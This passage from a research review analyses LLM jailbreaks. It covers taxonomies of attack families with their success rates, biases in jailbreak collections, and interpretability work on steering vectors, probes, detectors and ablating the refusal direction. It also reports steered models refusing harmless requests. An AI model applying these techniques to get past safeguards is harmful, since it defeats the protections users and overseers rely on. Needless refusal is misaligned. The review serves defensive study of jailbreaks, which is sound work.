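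Giarrusso and colleagues collected their own set by asking 48 students in a master's course in Rome to spend two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Some of the nine tasks were jailbreaks in the usual sense, such as getting dangerous information, while others involved extracting a hidden word or making the model hallucinate. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Because the researchers kept the failures, they could calculate a success rate for each of seven families of techniques. A conversation could belong to more than one family.

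| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

("Data poisoning" here means slipping false premises, bad examples or gradually worsening requests into the conversation. It has nothing to do with the model's training data.)

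The families differ less than the ranking suggests. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between data poisoning and encoding about one time in 25, and that is the largest gap among the seven families. The tasks also varied in difficulty, and one had a success rate of 48%. Techniques within a family can differ more than the families do. For example, 11.9% of goal conflict conversations succeeded, but forcing the opening of the reply, a technique in that family, succeeded 31.1% of the time when students combined it with other techniques.

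Combining families of techniques didn't help much overall. The conversations that used any technique averaged a little under two families each, and so did the successful ones. Wei and colleagues found that combined attacks did far better than single ones, but they chose their combinations deliberately and tested them on much stronger models.

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), later renamed *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues collected attack methods instead of prompts. They ran 17 attacks on eight models, using the same 160 questions and the same judge, and sorted the attacks by how they are made. People write some by hand and make others by obfuscating the question. Algorithms produce others by mutating existing jailbreaks, revising a prompt in response to feedback, or using a model fine-tuned for the purpose. One attack leaves the question unchanged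 and alters only the settings for generating text.

### What the taxonomies sort by

JailbreakRadar's categories are useful for learning what resources or access an attack needs, but they do not describe what is in the prompt. Most other taxonomies are meant to describe the prompt, though they differ in which features they sort by.

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by linguistic level. For example, an encoding works at the level of spelling, and a role play at the level of pragmatics, which concerns how context affects meaning. The paper classifies the attacker's aim separately. The seven families from Giarrusso and colleagues are meant to reflect how a prompt gets past the safeguards, and a prompt can belong to several.

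MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark described earlier, wanted two organizations to be able to classify the same prompt and get the same result. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy for this purpose. It is a tree with four families at the top, and every prompt goes to exactly one leaf, so the benchmark can sample evenly from different kinds of attack and report a separate result for each. But WildTeaming's average of six tactics per prompt suggests that most jailbreaks combine tactics, and a single leaf can't record the combination.

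The most thorough comparison of such schemes comes from research on prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker's text overrides an application's instructions, for instance from inside an email that an AI assistant reads. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking but shares many of its tactics. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present the PIAtlas taxonomy and compare it with 44 earlier ones, several of them for jailbreaks.

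PIAtlas sorts attacks into six classes by what the attacker changes in the text while the request stays the same. The classes are instruction manipulation (the instruction itself), structural spoofing (the instruction's apparent source), obfuscation (how easily a filter can read the instruction), social engineering (the reason given for complying), scenario framing (the situation) and output coercion (the form of the reply). An attack can belong to any number of classes.

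A single jailbreak can give the model a character to play, forbid it to refuse and encode the request. The schemes divide up such a jailbreak as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Giarrusso and colleagues | Maple and colleagues (MLCommons) | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character to play | Impersonation | Overt carriers | Scenario framing |
| Rules against refusing | Goal conflict | No category of its own | Output coercion |
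| Encoded request | Encoding and obfuscation | Encoding abuse | Obfuscation |
| Whole prompt | Three families | One leaf | At least three classes |

The schemes largely agree on how to classify the encoding and the character, but they differ on the rules against refusing. Rao and colleagues call these rules a semantic technique, while Wei and colleagues treat them as a case of competing objectives. Someone counting attacks under the MLCommons scheme would record the whole prompt as either role play or encoding, depending on which seemed dominant. JailbreakRadar might list it as obfuscation, or as a human-written prompt if someone had copied it from a forum.

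Other tactics are harder to match across taxonomies. Giarrusso and colleagues classify repeating an instruction as persuasion, while PIAtlas puts it under instruction manipulation, as a form of emphasis. They classify filling a prompt with examples of a model complying as data poisoning, but in PIAtlas it can be structural spoofing. Rao and colleagues' pragmatic level includes tactics from four of the six PIAtlas classes. The domain-based taxonomy instead groups attacks by regions of the training data.

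Categories with similar names can also contain different attacks, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that role-play prompts and "wrappers and schemas" were among the most effective attacks. Wrappers, which put a request inside something like a JSON file or a block of code, belong to the family called encoding abuse. Encoding came last in the Rome results, but that category contains different attacks, and the Rome students were also attacking a small model that may not have been able to decode much.

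Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from the 44 schemes. Of these, 779 fit at least one of PIAtlas's six classes, and none required a seventh. The other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal, how the text arrives or how someone generated it. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization are in this group because they explain why attacks work and could apply to prompts of many forms.

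Fitting every attack into six classes gives only weak evidence for a few underlying causes. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately set aside other ways the attacks varied, and they chose classes broad enough to hold any number of attacks.

### Which tactics occur together

In the same project, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks to measure how attacks combine classes. The median template belonged to two classes, 77% belonged to one or two, and none belonged to more than five. They conclude that attackers choose from a small set of combinations.

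Raw counts of pairs are hard to interpret without knowing how many would arise by chance. Social engineering and scenario framing occur together in 482 templates. Social engineering appears in 29.5% of the whole set and scenario framing in 13.6%, so about 187 templates would have both if the two were independent. Most of the apparent link may come from the habits of one team of benchmark writers, rather than from a general preference among attackers for pairing a fictional situation with a reason to comply. That team's benchmark, BrowseSafe, has 1,079 templates, of which 82% use social engineering and 51% use scenario framing. Independent choices within BrowseSafe alone would give about 450 such pairs.

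Their attempt to recover the classes from the text ran into the same difficulty. They converted the templates into sentence embeddings, with an instruction to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic, and grouped them with an algorithm. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, while sorting the templates by benchmark scored 0.40. In a coarser map with ten clusters, two templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. Wording peculiar to a source can easily obscure the tactic. WildTeaming partly avoided this by comparing short definitions, but GPT-4 wrote many of those definitions, using whatever words the prompt suggested.

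Two studies compared labels assigned by people and by models. One of the PIAtlas researchers labeled 300 records without seeing Claude's answers, and the two sets of classes agreed closely, scoring 0.97 out of 1. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 their taxonomy and asked which techniques in a conversation were about to make the model comply. GPT-5 found only 26% of the families that human annotators had marked, but its task was harder because it had to judge what would work as well as what was present. The difference suggests that people and models can agree on what a prompt contains and still disagree on which part matters.

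### Does a category name a cause?

Nearly all of these schemes use the word "mechanism", which can mean either what an attacker does to a prompt, such as encoding it, or what goes wrong inside the model. Maple and colleagues define their categories by how a prompt manipulates the model's behavior, but their rules assign a prompt to a leaf category based only on the prompt itself. Damianakis and Psounis come closer to a claim about models. They tie each class to one of six decisions a model makes about an instruction, and say they would merge two classes if models turned out to make both decisions at once. But they describe this as a simplified account of a model's behavior, not its architecture.

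A category of prompts identifies a cause only if knowing that a prompt belongs to it predicts something about models that doesn't already follow from the category's definition. It might predict which models fail, which defenses help or which activations change. The JailbreakRadar results can help test whether categories predict which models fail. The table gives attack success rates for five of the attacks and for the questions asked plainly.

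| Attack | Category | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a role play | Human-written | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| MasterKey | Fine-tuned attacker | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Base64 | Obfuscation | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Translation into Zulu | Obfuscation | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| DrAttack | Obfuscation | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
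| No attack | | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

AIM and MasterKey are in different categories, but their results across all eight models have a correlation above 0.99. The results are so similar because the two attacks are versions of the same role play. MasterKey uses a fine-tuned model to rewrite jailbreaks, and Chu and colleagues applied it to AIM. The prompt's content, rather than the method used to produce it, predicted which models would fail.

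The obfuscation category does somewhat better. Base64 worked best on GPT-4 and Zulu on both GPT models, and Chu and colleagues suggest that weaker models couldn't read the disguised text. This matches what Wei and colleagues saw with Base64. DrAttack doesn't fit this pattern. It splits a question into fragments and swaps some of the words for synonyms, which any model can follow, and it succeeded more often than the plain questions on six of the eight models. So "obfuscation" contains at least two kinds of attack, best distinguished by whether reading the prompt takes an ability that only some models have.

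Llama 3's zero success rate for AIM is also odd because the model answered 39% of the same questions when Chu and colleagues asked them plainly. The questions cover matters such as political campaigning, which many models will discuss. Adding the jailbreak made Llama 3 refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. The zero therefore measures how well the model recognizes a famous prompt, and gives little information about whether the weakness that AIM once exploited is still there.

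Defenses offer a second check, and one of JailbreakRadar's categories correctly predicts which defense will work. Chu and colleagues report that even lightweight external filters completely stopped the attacks that mutate existing jailbreaks. They attribute this to the attacks starting from human-written prompts and ending up looking alike. The prediction holds because the attacks share wording, which a filter can detect even if they exploit no shared weakness in the model. A better test would use a defense that changes the model itself, on attacks from one category that have no text in common.

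People have sorted jailbreaks into families by reading the prompts. Researchers have also looked for clusters of attacks in activations, and these clusters need not match those families. The two have to be compared before a taxonomy of prompts can support any conclusion about activations.

### How collections become lopsided

Maple and colleagues warn that widely publicized styles dominate collections of jailbreaks, so these collections are not random samples of the jailbreaks that exist. Chu and colleagues, for example, took the three prompts with the most votes on a website. Wei and colleagues had also taken their user-written prompts from a site with voting, and both studies include AIM and a version of "developer mode". When later researchers reuse these prompts, or use them as seeds for automated attacks, a few forum posts end up representing all the jailbreaks people can devise.

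Copying also inflates counts. When Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets, nearly half of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates. Even with those removed, 2,000 of the 4,663 templates they labeled came from a single benchmark that combines five wrappers with 400 tool names, so five wrappers account for 43% of the data on how common each class is.

A competition with live defenses produced a different mix. In LLMail-Inject, contestants tried to get instructions past the safeguards of a simulated email assistant and could adapt after each failure. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of a sample of their templates, compared with 5% of those from the benchmarks, while scenario framing appeared in 4%, compared with 14%. The comparison is imperfect because the sample overrepresented attempts that had triggered an action, and email injection isn't jailbreaking. Still, how often a tactic appears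 in a benchmark is evidently a poor guide to what a determined attacker would use.

WildTeaming's filter favored attacks that work on a small model, Tulu2-7B. A prompt in an encoding that Tulu2-7B couldn't read would not have drawn a harmful answer, so the filter would have discarded it. If the chatbot's original reply was encoded too, the moderation tool might never have flagged the conversation. The collection therefore probably has too few of the attacks that Wei and colleagues used to illustrate mismatched generalization. The filter may also have passed some prompts that weren't jailbreaks, since a Llama 2 model trained on the standard Tulu 2 data answered 20.8% of plain harmful requests.

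Filtering by success also removes patched attacks. AIM succeeded on 99% of questions with GPT-3.5 and on none with Llama 3. A collection of only the attacks that worked on Llama 3 would omit AIM, and its readers might conclude that role play had never been much of a problem. The collection would reflect the defenses at one moment and leave out the best-known weaknesses, because developers had addressed those first.

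Discarding failed attempts does the most damage to claims about which attacks work. Impersonation appears in 57% of Giarrusso and colleagues' 185 successful jailbreaks of Minerva, but mostly because students tried it so often, since it appears in 51% of all the conversations. Data poisoning worked more often than goal conflict when students used it, but goal conflict had more than twice as many successes, 74 to 34. If the collection had included only successes, impersonation would have looked like the best way to jailbreak Minerva, and goal conflict would have looked more important than data poisoning. WildTeaming's counts have this limitation because they cover only prompts that succeeded.

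The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded also affects which kinds of attack look effective. A lenient judge favors attacks that produce long but confused answers, and the gap Nguyen and colleagues found for translation attacks shows how much this can change the measured success of a whole category. Chu and colleagues used a stricter judge, which counted an attack as successful only if the answer added something to the question, gave what the attacker wanted and contained the requested content. It agreed with human annotators on about 95% of 640 answers. WildTeaming used Llama Guard to decide which prompts entered the collection, so any mistakes affected the list of tactics before anyone counted the tactics.

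A judge's limitations can also keep a category of attack out of the results. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks for the MLCommons benchmark but left out results for the one based on framing and deception because their automated evaluator couldn't handle it properly.

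## Whether different attacks share an internal component

Two studies compared how jailbreaks affect a model's activations and reached opposite conclusions. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) conclude that different attacks probably share a mechanism, because a vector computed from one attack family can stop the others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) conclude that attacks exploit distinct features, because a classifier trained on some families often fails on a new one.

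### Building a jailbreak vector

Ball and colleagues ran 25 types of attack on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Most of the attacks came from Wei and colleagues. The additions included optimized suffixes and requests split into pieces. For each attack family j, they computed a jailbreak vector from pairs of prompts:

vⱼ = (1/|D|) Σ (a_jailbreak − a_plain)

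D is a set of 282 pairs drawn from 352 harmful requests. In each pair, a_jailbreak is the activation at the last token of the instruction when the request comes with the attack, and a_plain is the activation for the same request alone. Subtracting a_plain cancels much of what the request contributes and leaves what the attack adds. The activations come from a middle layer, where earlier work had found steering most effective.

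They built vectors only for attacks that worked, 12 to 14 per model. They had excluded Base64 and a simple letter-shifting cipher from the start, and they dropped leetspeak and text without vowels because these succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests. The set therefore lacks the attacks that best illustrate mismatched generalization, though it includes a few others that Wei and colleagues attribute to that cause, such as hiding a request among unrelated tasks.

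The 2024 preprint of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* also plotted the change for each prompt, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The changes clustered by type of attack. This is expected when every prompt in a family contains the same long passage, but the optimized suffixes also formed a cluster, even though they differed from request to request. On the Vicuna models, related attacks also sat close together. The AIM role play was near a forced opening written in a villain's voice, although Giarrusso and colleagues put role play and forced openings in different families. This grouping was weaker on Qwen and MPT.

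The vectors nevertheless pointed partly the same way. Their cosine similarities were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 in the preprint, and the averages for the four models ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 in the published version. In a simple model, each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a part common to all families and a part unique to its own, with all these parts perpendicular to each other. The cosine similarity of two families' vectors is then the squared length of the common part. At 0.5, the common and unique parts are equally long, so the attacks can share a substantial change and still form separate clusters.

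The component that jailbreak vectors share may have nothing to do with safety. Activations in language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated vectors look similar. Ball and colleagues checked for this with two control vectors, one for translating requests into Italian, which seldom worked as a jailbreak, and one for happy versus sad statements. Both controls were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, though the gap was smaller on MPT.

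These controls don't rule out that the vectors may share a component simply because most of the attacks surround a short question with a longer prompt full of instructions. Wei and colleagues' deliberately weakened attacks would make a better control, because they surround the question with similar text but usually fail. Three of them were in the dataset, and each worked on fewer than 8% of requests on Vicuna 13B. The study didn't build vectors from them because it used only effective attacks.

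### Stopping one attack with another's vector

Similar vectors might still have different effects, so Ball and colleagues also steered the model with them. For each family, they took 20 successful jailbreaks that they hadn't used to build the vector, then subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and included a random one to check whether any disturbance of that size would break a jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over all families, including the vector's own.

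| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules against refusing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| AIM role play | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Optimized suffix | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not built |
| Request hidden among other tasks | 1.9 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Wikipedia article with a title | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Random | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

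At most 14% of the attacks still worked with any jailbreak vector on any of the four models. The vector from optimized suffixes, which are mostly gibberish, stopped every attack in readable English that it was tested on. The three Llama models in the study resisted most of the attacks, but a 26th attack, which combines several tactics with an optimized suffix, worked on at least 78% of requests. With jailbreak vectors, between 0% and 18% of these attacks still worked, compared with 57% to 85% with a random vector. The Llama results come from only two or three vectors per model.

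Some results differ from the averages. On Vicuna 7B, the vector for jailbreaks that hide a request among other tasks stopped all 20 jailbreaks in its own family but left 35% of the AIM jailbreaks working. On MPT, the vector for one Wikipedia attack left 55% of the jailbreaks that restrict writing style working. Each percentage is based on 20 examples, so these figures are rough, but some pairs of families evidently have less in common than others.

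Steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by up to 2.8 points on the Vicuna models and MPT, up to 5 points on the Llama models and 16 points on Qwen. The vectors worked almost perfectly on Qwen, but part of that success may come from steering the model too strongly. Testing the steered model on harmless requests wrapped in the same attacks would help to settle this.

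More fundamentally, a vector can restore refusal without reversing what the attack did. Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and adding it could make models refuse harmless questions, such as one about gardening communities. On every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed moderately away from it. Subtracting any jailbreak vector on those models therefore adds some of the harmfulness vector, which could produce a refusal regardless of how the jailbreak worked.

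The reverse experiment added the vectors to the activations for requests without a jailbreak. Between 27% and 93% of the requests then succeeded, depending on the model and the vector, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. So the vectors capture changes that can cause compliance, but they don't capture everything about an attack. On Qwen, a prompt that hid the request among poems succeeded 30% of the time, while its vector succeeded 84% of the time. For style restrictions combined with JSON output, the prompt succeeded 36% of the time and the vector 27%.

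The layer matters too. When they steered Qwen at layer 4 of 40, between 63% and 74% of the jailbreaks survived, hardly better than the 77% for a random vector. At layer 15, the range was 0.4% to 23%. Whatever lets one family's vector stop another is available by the middle of the network, well before the output, but steering did not find it near the input. (Steering at early layers is often ineffective, so this doesn't prove that the attacks start out different.)

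### How much of the common change is harmfulness?

If jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model, they should make its activations less similar to the harmfulness vector. Ball and colleagues measured this similarity at each token. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, it rose sharply toward the end of the instruction. With successful jailbreaks, the similarity at that point was lower on most of the models, though only slightly lower on MPT.

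The size of the drop in measured harmfulness was a poor predictor of an attack's success. The two largest drops came from hiding the request among unrelated tasks and hiding it among poems, but on Vicuna 13B the poem attack worked on only 33% of requests, compared with 97% for AIM. On Qwen, a role play as an evil confidant reduced measured harmfulness relatively little and still succeeded 96% of the time. The attacks with the largest drops contain several harmless writing tasks, so the activation at the end of the prompt may be lower because most of the prompt is harmless.

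They also measured harmfulness only on jailbreaks that succeeded. This can show that successful attacks lower harmfulness, but not whether the drop is why they succeed. Testing that would require comparing them with failed attempts from the same family.

They got closer to an answer by removing the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and steering with what was left, the residual vector. If h is the harmfulness vector, the residual is

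rⱼ = vⱼ − (⟨vⱼ, h⟩ / ‖h‖²) h

where ⟨vⱼ, h⟩ is the inner product. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that still worked after each kind of steering.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Residual vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
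| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

(For Llama 3 8B, the summary repeats the residual figure for Llama 3.2 3B, apparently by mistake. The detailed results average 18.8%.)

Ball and colleagues compare the residual vectors with 100%, the success rate without steering, and conclude that meaningful transfer remains. The random vector is a better baseline because it shows the effect of disturbance alone. Removing harmfulness from the vectors reduced their advantage over the random vector by about 70% on the two Vicuna models and Llama 2, by about half on Qwen and Llama 3.2, and by 3% on MPT. So harmfulness accounts for much of the transfer on most of these models, and something else accounts for the rest.

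Oddly, removing the harmfulness component from the vectors hardly changed how similar they were to one another. This is mathematically possible. For example, if two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and each has a similarity of −0.4 with the harmfulness vector, removing that component lowers their similarity only to (0.6 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.52. A small part of a vector can produce most of its effect, so cosine similarity alone is not a good basis for inferring a shared mechanism.

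The results for MPT are harder to interpret. Its jailbreak vectors may share a component unrelated to harmfulness, or the method may have found a poor harmfulness vector for that model. The published example of steering MPT with the harmfulness vector supports the second explanation, because MPT replied that it could not advocate for a social movement and then suggested peaceful ways to do so. For the other models, the harmfulness vector may also mix recognition of harm with the decision to refuse, which later work separates.

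### Predicting which attacks will succeed

Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests on five models: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. An automated judge decided which attempts had worked. They trained probes to predict the judge's verdict from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

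The linear probe computes

ŷ = sigmoid(w · x + w₀)

where x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and the sigmoid function turns the total into a probability. Each number in the activation can only push the prediction steadily up or steadily down. Suppose, though, that an attack succeeds when some number is either far above or far below its usual value. A single weight can't express that. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can. The one in this study computes eight weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the results. A third probe used a small transformer.

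On attack families in their training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate on the two Llama models and Ministral and at least 70% accurate on Qwen and Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. Mean accuracy on the left-out attack was typically below 70%. Many probes did worse than guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. The linear, MLP and transformer probes all had this problem. Results on left-out attacks were consistently better for Ministral, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, than for the other models.

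This held-out result is evidence against a simple signature of success common to all attacks. But the high accuracy on known families may not have reflected such a signature, because some attacks succeed far more often than others. If one family works 90% of the time and another works 10% of the time, a probe that identifies the family and predicts its usual result will be right 90% of the time without detecting what makes any particular prompt work. This shortcut doesn't help on a new family, whose usual result the probe hasn't learned. Ball and colleagues' clusters suggest that the family is easy to identify from activations. Balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset, as Kirch and colleagues did, doesn't remove the shortcut unless each family is balanced too.

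For some models, the probes also had few successful attacks to learn from. On Llama 3.2, the median attack succeeded on 2% of requests, or about six of 300, and the best one on 14%. On Ministral, the median was 26%. The better results on held-out attacks for Ministral might come from its lack of safety training or from having more examples. Kirch and colleagues caution that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

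### Steering with the probes

Kirch and colleagues then steered with the probes to test causation. For the linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weights. For the other probes, the direction that raises the prediction depends on the current activation. They therefore chose a target for the probe's output and moved the activation toward it in small steps:

h ← h − η ∂L/∂h

where L is the squared distance from the target and η is the step size. They applied these changes at every token in the model's middle layer, using settings that had little effect on MMLU scores.

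Steering with the MLP probe worked best in both directions. Pushing activations toward predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushing them toward predicted failure reduced harmful answers more than a short round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. The researchers take this as evidence that the relevant features are non-linear. That inference is less certain than the result itself, because the MLP method also adjusts the push to each activation, while the linear method pushes every activation by the same amount. Moving the linear probe's output toward a target in the same way would show whether the advantage comes from non-linear features or from this adjustment.

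The steering experiment also doesn't settle the dispute over shared causes, because it used 100 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak around them. It shows that the probes found something that affects whether a model complies, but not that one family of jailbreaks works through features another family doesn't use. Testing that would require training a probe on some families and using it to stop jailbreaks from a family left out of its training, which is much closer to what Ball and colleagues did with their vectors.

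### Do other studies test unseen attacks?

Several later papers report that jailbreaks have a consistent internal signature. In one of them, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers on activations from eight models and reliably separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in most layers. They also estimated which layers carried the strongest signal for a given prompt and skipped those layers while the model ran. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got proper answers.

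Kadali and Papalexakis did not test their method on families of jailbreaks that were absent from its training data. They took the training jailbreaks and the test prompts from the same public collection of prompts found online, and both sets consist mainly of role play and instructions to ignore safety rules. They state that they included no optimized suffixes or automated rewriting and leave such attacks to future work. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through were role plays, so the method missed some attacks even within a family it had trained on.

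The signature may not have much to do with safety either. It also appeared in models with no safety training, such as GPT-J, where the classifiers must be detecting how jailbreaks are written. The blocking experiment used a version of Llama 3.1 with its refusal behavior removed, and it counted garbled output as a successful defense. It therefore can't show that skipping layers restores a model's own ability to refuse.

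In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on twelve attack families and four models. One of their detectors is a linear probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none from the twelve families. On average, it gave a random jailbreak a higher score than a random harmless prompt 88% to 95% of the time, so something in the activations carries over to most unseen attacks. But when they set the threshold to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts, the probe caught 40% to 71% of jailbreaks, averaged over families. On three of the models, it caught almost none of the attacks from SAA, which combines a fixed template with an optimized suffix.

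A second detector uses 1,600 stored prompts for comparison. When they replaced 200 of these with prompts resembling SAA, detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered detection of SAA and cut the average for the others from 47% to about 10%. If all attacks left the same trace, better examples of one should have improved detection of the others.

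Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tried to recognize when a series of attacks comes from a new method. Their test compares the attacks' activations with those of each known method and flags a new one only if none of them fits. Two versions detected 46% and 65% of the unseen sources. Many new attacks therefore differ from every known one, at least by this test. The ones it missed may resemble known attacks, or they may differ in ways it can't measure.

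Some evidence that a direction transfers comes from easier tests. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that, in a model that processes images and text, a direction estimated from one category of harm also reduced jailbreaks in four others. This shows that the direction generalizes across subjects, but not whether a direction learned from one kind of attack works against another.

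### How both results can hold

Ball and colleagues asked whether counteracting the change one attack makes inside the model restores refusal against other attacks, while Kirch and colleagues asked whether the signs that predict success in some attacks also predict it in others. Counteracting one attack's change can restore refusal against other attacks even if those attacks don't share the same signs of success.

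In the two-number example, the model refuses when the first number is above 2. Attack A moves a harmful request from (3, 1) to (1.2, 2.5), and attack B moves the same request to (1.5, −1). Subtracting A's change from the request disguised by B gives (3.3, −2.5). The first number is above 2 again, so the model refuses, even though the two attacks move the request in nearly perpendicular directions.

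Suppose we train a probe on attack A. A failed attempt moves the request only a third of the way, to (2.4, 1.5), and the probe draws its boundary halfway between the failed attempt and the successful one. For attack B, the successful attempt is at (1.5, −1) and a similar failed one is at (2.5, 0.33). Both fall on the failure side of the boundary, mostly because of the second number. The probe labels every attempt with B a failure, so it does no better than guessing on a balanced test. It could do worse than guessing if the second number rose with success in one family and fell with success in another.

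On this view, attacks have different effects in the early layers, depending on how the attacker disguised the request, but by the middle layers they share some effect, such as a weaker signal of harm. Neither study tested this interpretation. The studies also used different models and attacks, which may explain some of their disagreement.

In Qwen, vectors transferred between attack families at the middle layers but hardly at layer 4. *HARC* (2026) plots requests along separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and reports that requests disguised as code fall in a different region from role plays. Kumar and Ahuja, who favor explaining each jailbreak separately, restored refusal in a Llama model with an average of six small changes per prompt. Their method chooses the changes separately for each prompt, so the low average could reflect either a few recurring causes or many different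 ones.

A common end state is also the easiest shared component to find. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) describes jailbreaks mathematically as input changes that move a model from refusing to answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. The paper splits the effect of these changes into contributions from different parts of the network, plus a final term for the part of the choice between answering and refusing that doesn't depend on the model's interpretation of harm. Across several attack methods, the shifts in successful jailbreaks aligned largely with that final term. But any successful jailbreak must align with it to some extent. The framework also assumes that the interpretation of harm stays intact, whereas Ball and colleagues found that it usually weakens.

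A decisive experiment would run both tests on the same models, requests and attacks. Researchers would leave out one broad family of attacks at a time, such as all encodings, and find the direction that the remaining jailbreak vectors share. For each jailbreak in the omitted family, they would then reset the activation to its value for the plain request, but only along that direction. Kumar and Ahuja already copy values from the plain request in this way. The reset removes only the change the attack made along that direction, so it would not affect an attack that made no such change.

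If resetting the common direction restores refusal in every held-out family of attacks, and the model still answers harmless requests wrapped in the same attacks, then the attacks share a component that matters to their success. To test whether families work by different routes, researchers would undo the changes specific to one family at earlier layers. If the routes differ, this should stop that family's jailbreaks and leave other families' jailbreaks working. If resetting the common direction works only within certain groups of attacks, the jailbreaks have several causes, and the groups would show which attacks share each cause.

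## Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The harmfulness vector that Ball and colleagues used may partly represent refusal, since chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Separating the two matters because a jailbreak could stop the model from recognizing that a request is harmful, or it could stop that recognition from leading to a refusal.

### Removing the refusal direction

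Most later work takes its refusal direction from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Chat software wraps each request in a template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The tokens after the request are always the same, but their activations also depend on the text before them, so the researchers looked in those activations for signs of how the model was about to respond.

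At each of these tokens, in each layer, they computed a difference in means:

r = (1/|H|) Σ_H a(x) − (1/|N|) Σ_N a(x)

H is a set of 128 harmful requests, N is a set of 128 harmless ones, and a(x) is the activation for request x. The calculation gave one candidate per token and layer. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests with little effect on the model's other behavior.

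To test whether the model needs this direction in order to refuse, they removed it:

a′ = a − (r̂ · a) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In the earlier two-number example, harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so r̂ is (1, 0). Removal moves both averages to (0, 1), so they no longer differ along that direction. The researchers removed the direction at every token and layer so that later layers could not bring it back.

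Removing the direction r made the models largely stop refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, which would be unlikely if r were only correlated with refusal. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

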